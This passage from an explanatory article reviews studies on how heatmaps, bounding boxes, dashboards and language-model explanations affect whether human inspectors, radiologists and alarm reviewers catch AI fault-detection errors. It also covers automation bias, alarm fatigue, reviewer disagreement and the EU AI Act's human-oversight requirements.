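The last row shows whether people noticed the AI's mistakes. With heatmaps, the factory workers overruled more of the wrong verdicts, while the radiologists overruled fewer. The radiologists' overall gain therefore came from following the AI more often when it was right. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only in the factory.

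Both results in that row are less certain than the number of participants suggests. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The difference between the two groups of workers was statistically significant, but the result might have changed if the AI had been wrong about five other boards. The paper reports no significance test for the radiologists' difference.

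The workers may have done better because they could check the heatmap easily. Each had a photograph of a faultless board, so they could compare the highlighted spot on both boards and see whether a component was missing. They took about five seconds per board. The radiologists had no picture of the same patient without a lesion. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

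### A correct alarm with a misplaced explanation

An explanation can be wrong even when the alarm is right, as it was for the VAV unit with the working valve. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested how people respond to such cases. In the second of two experiments, 30 people from a university's participant pool had five seconds per picture to look for a fractured bar among the 81 in a chocolate mould.

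A simulated AI first announced whether the mould was faulty. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. The researchers placed some of these boxes on intact bars while the real fault was elsewhere. The table shows how often people made the wrong decision.

| Case | AI verdict only | With a box |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reported, box in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% |
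| Fault reported, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault missed by the AI | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| False alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Overall, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most of them were in the right place. But a misplaced box nearly doubled the error rate. When the box was on an intact bar, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of cases instead of 75%. Many apparently checked the box, saw that the bar was intact and decided that the AI had raised a false alarm.

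A technician could make the same mistake. If the detector correctly flags a failing hot-water supply but the attribution wrongly points to the heating valve, the technician may find that the valve works, close the ticket and miss the fault.

A correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 faulty moulds, and a misplaced one caused about 25, so I roughly estimate that the boxes would do more harm than good if more than about 55% of them were misplaced. In the industrial tests by Fung and colleagues, the top-ranked component was wrong more often than that. The comparison is loose because operators can look further down a ranked list, and people would presumably stop trusting a box that was usually wrong.

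The participants were not professional inspectors, and the researchers designed the pictures so that the fault was hard to find. Müller and colleagues note that earlier research on luggage screening and mammography also found that highlighting one place makes people worse at finding targets elsewhere.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: people overlook problems that the system did not flag, and they act on its wrong advice. Explanations may strengthen the second form. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, argues that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without evaluating what it says. It cites a study in which, when the model was wrong, people did best in the conditions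 they liked and trusted least.

In an experiment from August 2026 that closely resembles alarm review, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues asked 57 people to audit 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones (*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*). The AI was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the AI's verdict. A second had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. The third could ask a language model about the same information. Participants made a decision before and after using their interface.

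| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Appropriate self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Appropriate self-reliance measures how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. It fell sharply with the dashboard and was lowest with the language model. Participants still rated the language model's explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard's (4.10 versus 3.90).

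The improvement in correct decisions is less impressive than it looks, because someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time, about as often as the two groups with explanations. Those groups improved mainly by rejecting fewer correct verdicts.

The final decisions also suggest that the dashboard did less harm than the self-reliance scores imply. If people either accepted or rejected each verdict, the accuracy and agreement figures mean that they overruled about 30% of the wrong verdicts with no explanation, 30% with the dashboard and 20% with the language model. The dashboard would then have neither helped nor hindered people in catching the AI's mistakes. The participants had experience with AI but not necessarily with drones, and experts who knew the equipment might have rejected more of the wrong verdicts.

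Other studies have found similar results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that neither text nor visual explanations significantly helped people rely on the AI at the right times. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report, describes a study in which 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals deferred more to an AI when it gave a written explanation, even when its decisions were wrong.

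The Siemens workers show that this is not inevitable, and Müller's review suggests that it depends partly on the task. Saliency maps usually helped people judge the image itself only when the AI was right, but in tasks where people judged the AI, such as predicting whether it would be correct, the maps usually helped only when it was wrong. A technician asked "What is wrong with this unit?" may therefore miss a detector's mistake that they would catch if asked "Is this alarm justified?"

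### When explanations help

Several researchers think that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the model's answer. The heatmap in the Siemens factory did this because it pointed to a place where the worker could see the defect. An explanation like "Heating valve 74%" doesn't let a technician verify the answer without other evidence that the valve is faulty. For example, one of the LEAG operators said that someone standing beside an engine may hear a strange noise that no screen in the control room shows.

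The check must also take little effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares decision-support tools for industrial tasks, cites studies linking excessive reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. A one-line explanation with a link to the water-temperature log may therefore help experts catch mistakes better than a page of fluent reasoning, although none of these studies tested this.

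Forming their own judgement before seeing the model's also seems to help experts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same sign of over-reliance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. It recommends using the AI mainly as a quality check after the expert's own work, though some experts still accepted the AI's false positives.

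Having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion is not enough if they then abandon their decision too easily. Participants in the drone experiment recorded a first answer and still gave up many correct ones. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also had people choose first. In one group, those who were wrong switched to the right suggestion 76.7% of the time, but people switched to a wrong suggestion almost as often, 73.3% of the time. A monitoring team could ask technicians to name the evidence that changed their mind. Nguyen and colleagues recommend features like this, which force people to verify the evidence, but did not test any.

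Showing experts two contrasting answers also looks promising. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested people who rated the accuracy of sentences with an AI's help. They relied on the AI too much when they saw its judgement with its evidence or confidence, but less so when they saw two contrasting answers. For the VAV unit, software could present the case for a faulty valve beside the case for cool water.

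The other approach is to tell people where the AI is weak. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues found in two experiments that explaining one specific weakness improved performance (*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, 2025). The VAV dashboard could warn that the unit has no sensor for the water temperature. Unlike an attribution, this warning would be true for every alarm and would only need to be written once.

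None of these experiments tested technicians diagnosing a machine from its sensor readings. The Siemens workers come closest, but they judged photographs in which the fault was visible. A fault in a control loop may be several components away from the reading the explanation highlights.

### Alarm fatigue and disagreement

People who receive too many false alarms start to dismiss real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Three of the seven professionals surveyed by Fung and colleagues complained about false alarms, which one called "wild goose chases". In Siddiqui and colleagues' terms, false alarms raise the analyst's share of the misses. Suppose a company lowers its alarm threshold so that the detector flags 90% of faults instead of 80%. The extra false alarms tire the analyst, who now recognises only 60% of the flagged faults instead of 75%. The system then catches 54% of all faults,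 down from 60%.

An explanation does not show whether an alarm is false. Sipple's attributions add up to about 100% whether or not anything is broken, so a healthy laboratory unit would also get a list of suspected causes. But an explanation can help people dismiss a false alarm faster. In the chocolate experiment, the boxes cut the time people spent on a false alarm from 4.1 to 3.1 seconds, without significantly changing how often they were right.

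We don't know whether this would relieve fatigue over months of work, because the laboratory sessions were short and had many faults. Two thirds of the chocolate moulds and 14% of the circuit boards were faulty, which Senoner and colleagues say is more than the workers would normally see. An operator who finds one real fault a week may check explanations much less carefully.

Experts also differ in how far they follow an AI. By one measure, the teams in the sleep study adopted a median of about 46% of the AI's suggested changes, with values ranging from 10% to 78%. Whether an alarm is confirmed or dismissed could therefore depend on who is on duty.

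The LEAG operators raised this problem when they discussed the dashboard's feedback buttons. They worried that "chronic dissenters" would reject every alarm and that the detector would then stop showing real anomalies. They also expected colleagues to write conflicting notes about the same anomaly, leaving the next shift to work out which was correct.

A team could reduce both risks by keeping every verdict with the reviewer's name, rather than only the latest, and by waiting for the repair record before retraining on a disputed alarm. It could also give some alarms to two reviewers and show the attribution to only one. If both saw it, they might agree only because they had read the same chart.

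### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs of malfunction and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The article also requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. It does not prescribe an explanation method or a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch.

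The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes safety components used in running water, gas, heating or electricity supplies. A detector that protects a water-treatment plant could fall under it, while one that suggests maintenance visits to office VAV units probably would not. The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled Article 14 to apply to such infrastructure from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, so the date may have changed, and a plant's owner can find the one in force in the current consolidated text.
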